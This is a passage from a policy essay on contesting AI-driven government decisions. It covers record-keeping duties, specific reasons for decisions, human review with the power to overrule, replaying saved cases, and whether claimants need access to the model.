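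The first duty is emerging in Colorado, where a deployer's records may include version identifiers and changelogs, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. The saved record for an agent should include each search, message and document.

Reasons that name only a category of data are not enough. Kerry Thornhill gives an example in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment on Colorado's draft rules. An applicant told only that an employer considered "employment information" has nothing to investigate, but an applicant told that the file showed four months of relevant experience against a required twelve can dispute the record, the requirement or how the employer applied it. Thornhill also wants employers to state their own reasons for acting on a system's output separately from the factors behind that output, which would help when a model's written reasoning is unreliable.

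According to research that Diakopoulos cites, human reviewers need both the reasons for an output and the authority to reverse it. Wisconsin's corrections department expected its staff to disagree with tools like COMPAS in about 10% of cases. If an agency's reviewers almost never overrule the model, the agency should find out why, for example by giving them some files without the model's output. IRMI notes that Colorado requires human review only where it is commercially reasonable. That limit may be acceptable for decisions to close a shopping account, but it would be too weak for decisions about a family's food benefits.

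Outside testing has the highest value per dollar because one study can protect everyone the system is used to assess. Neither Wisconsin nor Houston had done enough of it, and tests at the provider's laboratory cannot replace it.

### Is access to the model necessary?

Some would say that a fresh human review makes access unnecessary. *Goldberg* gave families a new decider who had to rely on the evidence at the hearing, not a way to examine a caseworker's thinking. If an official decides Nadia's case from the original documents without seeing the model's answer, any bias or random variation in that answer no longer affects her. This review is quick, needs no technical expert and reveals no trade secrets.

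The argument is convincing when the question has a factual answer, such as whether a man's income is below the limit. It is weaker when the decision rests on a prediction, because neither Nadia nor an official can prove that she will repay. The official may also repeat the model's mistakes if they rely on a summary that an agent wrote. Review also doesn't help people who never appeal.

Others hold that a challenge means little without access to the model. The air traffic controllers could question the laboratory's director, but that was no substitute for retesting their samples. By the same logic, someone who can only tell a reviewer that a score feels wrong has no real opportunity to answer it. Access can also reveal that the same mistake affects thousands of people, which a single hearing would not.

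This is right about decisions that depend on a score or a judgment of suspicion, but access doesn't have to include the model's weights, which few experts could interpret. The closest equivalent to the controllers' second test is to rerun the saved case, with the option of changing its facts. An independent expert can do that without taking a copy of the model.

A third view is that systems nobody can examine should not decide such matters at all, because a government that chooses a tool it cannot explain should bear the consequences. Smith's remedy in Houston fits this view, because dropping the policy protected the teachers without revealing SAS's secrets. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, which reports recommendations from a workshop on government AI, likewise argues that contestability begins with the decision whether to automate.

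Human officials are hard to examine too. *Refugee Roulette*, a 2007 study of US asylum decisions, found that one Miami judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%. Unlike a model, a judge can't be tested 20 times on the same file. A model with good records of its decisions could therefore be easier to challenge than the official it replaces, and a ban on models might leave claimants with slower and less consistent decisions.

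But that reply only helps agencies that keep the records and allow the replays. An agency that cannot meet the minimum duties has a poor case for letting a frontier model stop anyone's benefits. It could still let the model approve claims, because due process protects people from loss, and a mistaken approval takes nothing from the claimant. Officials would decide the remaining claims. They should not know which claims the model has already reviewed, because they may treat its failure to approve a claim as a reason to refuse it.
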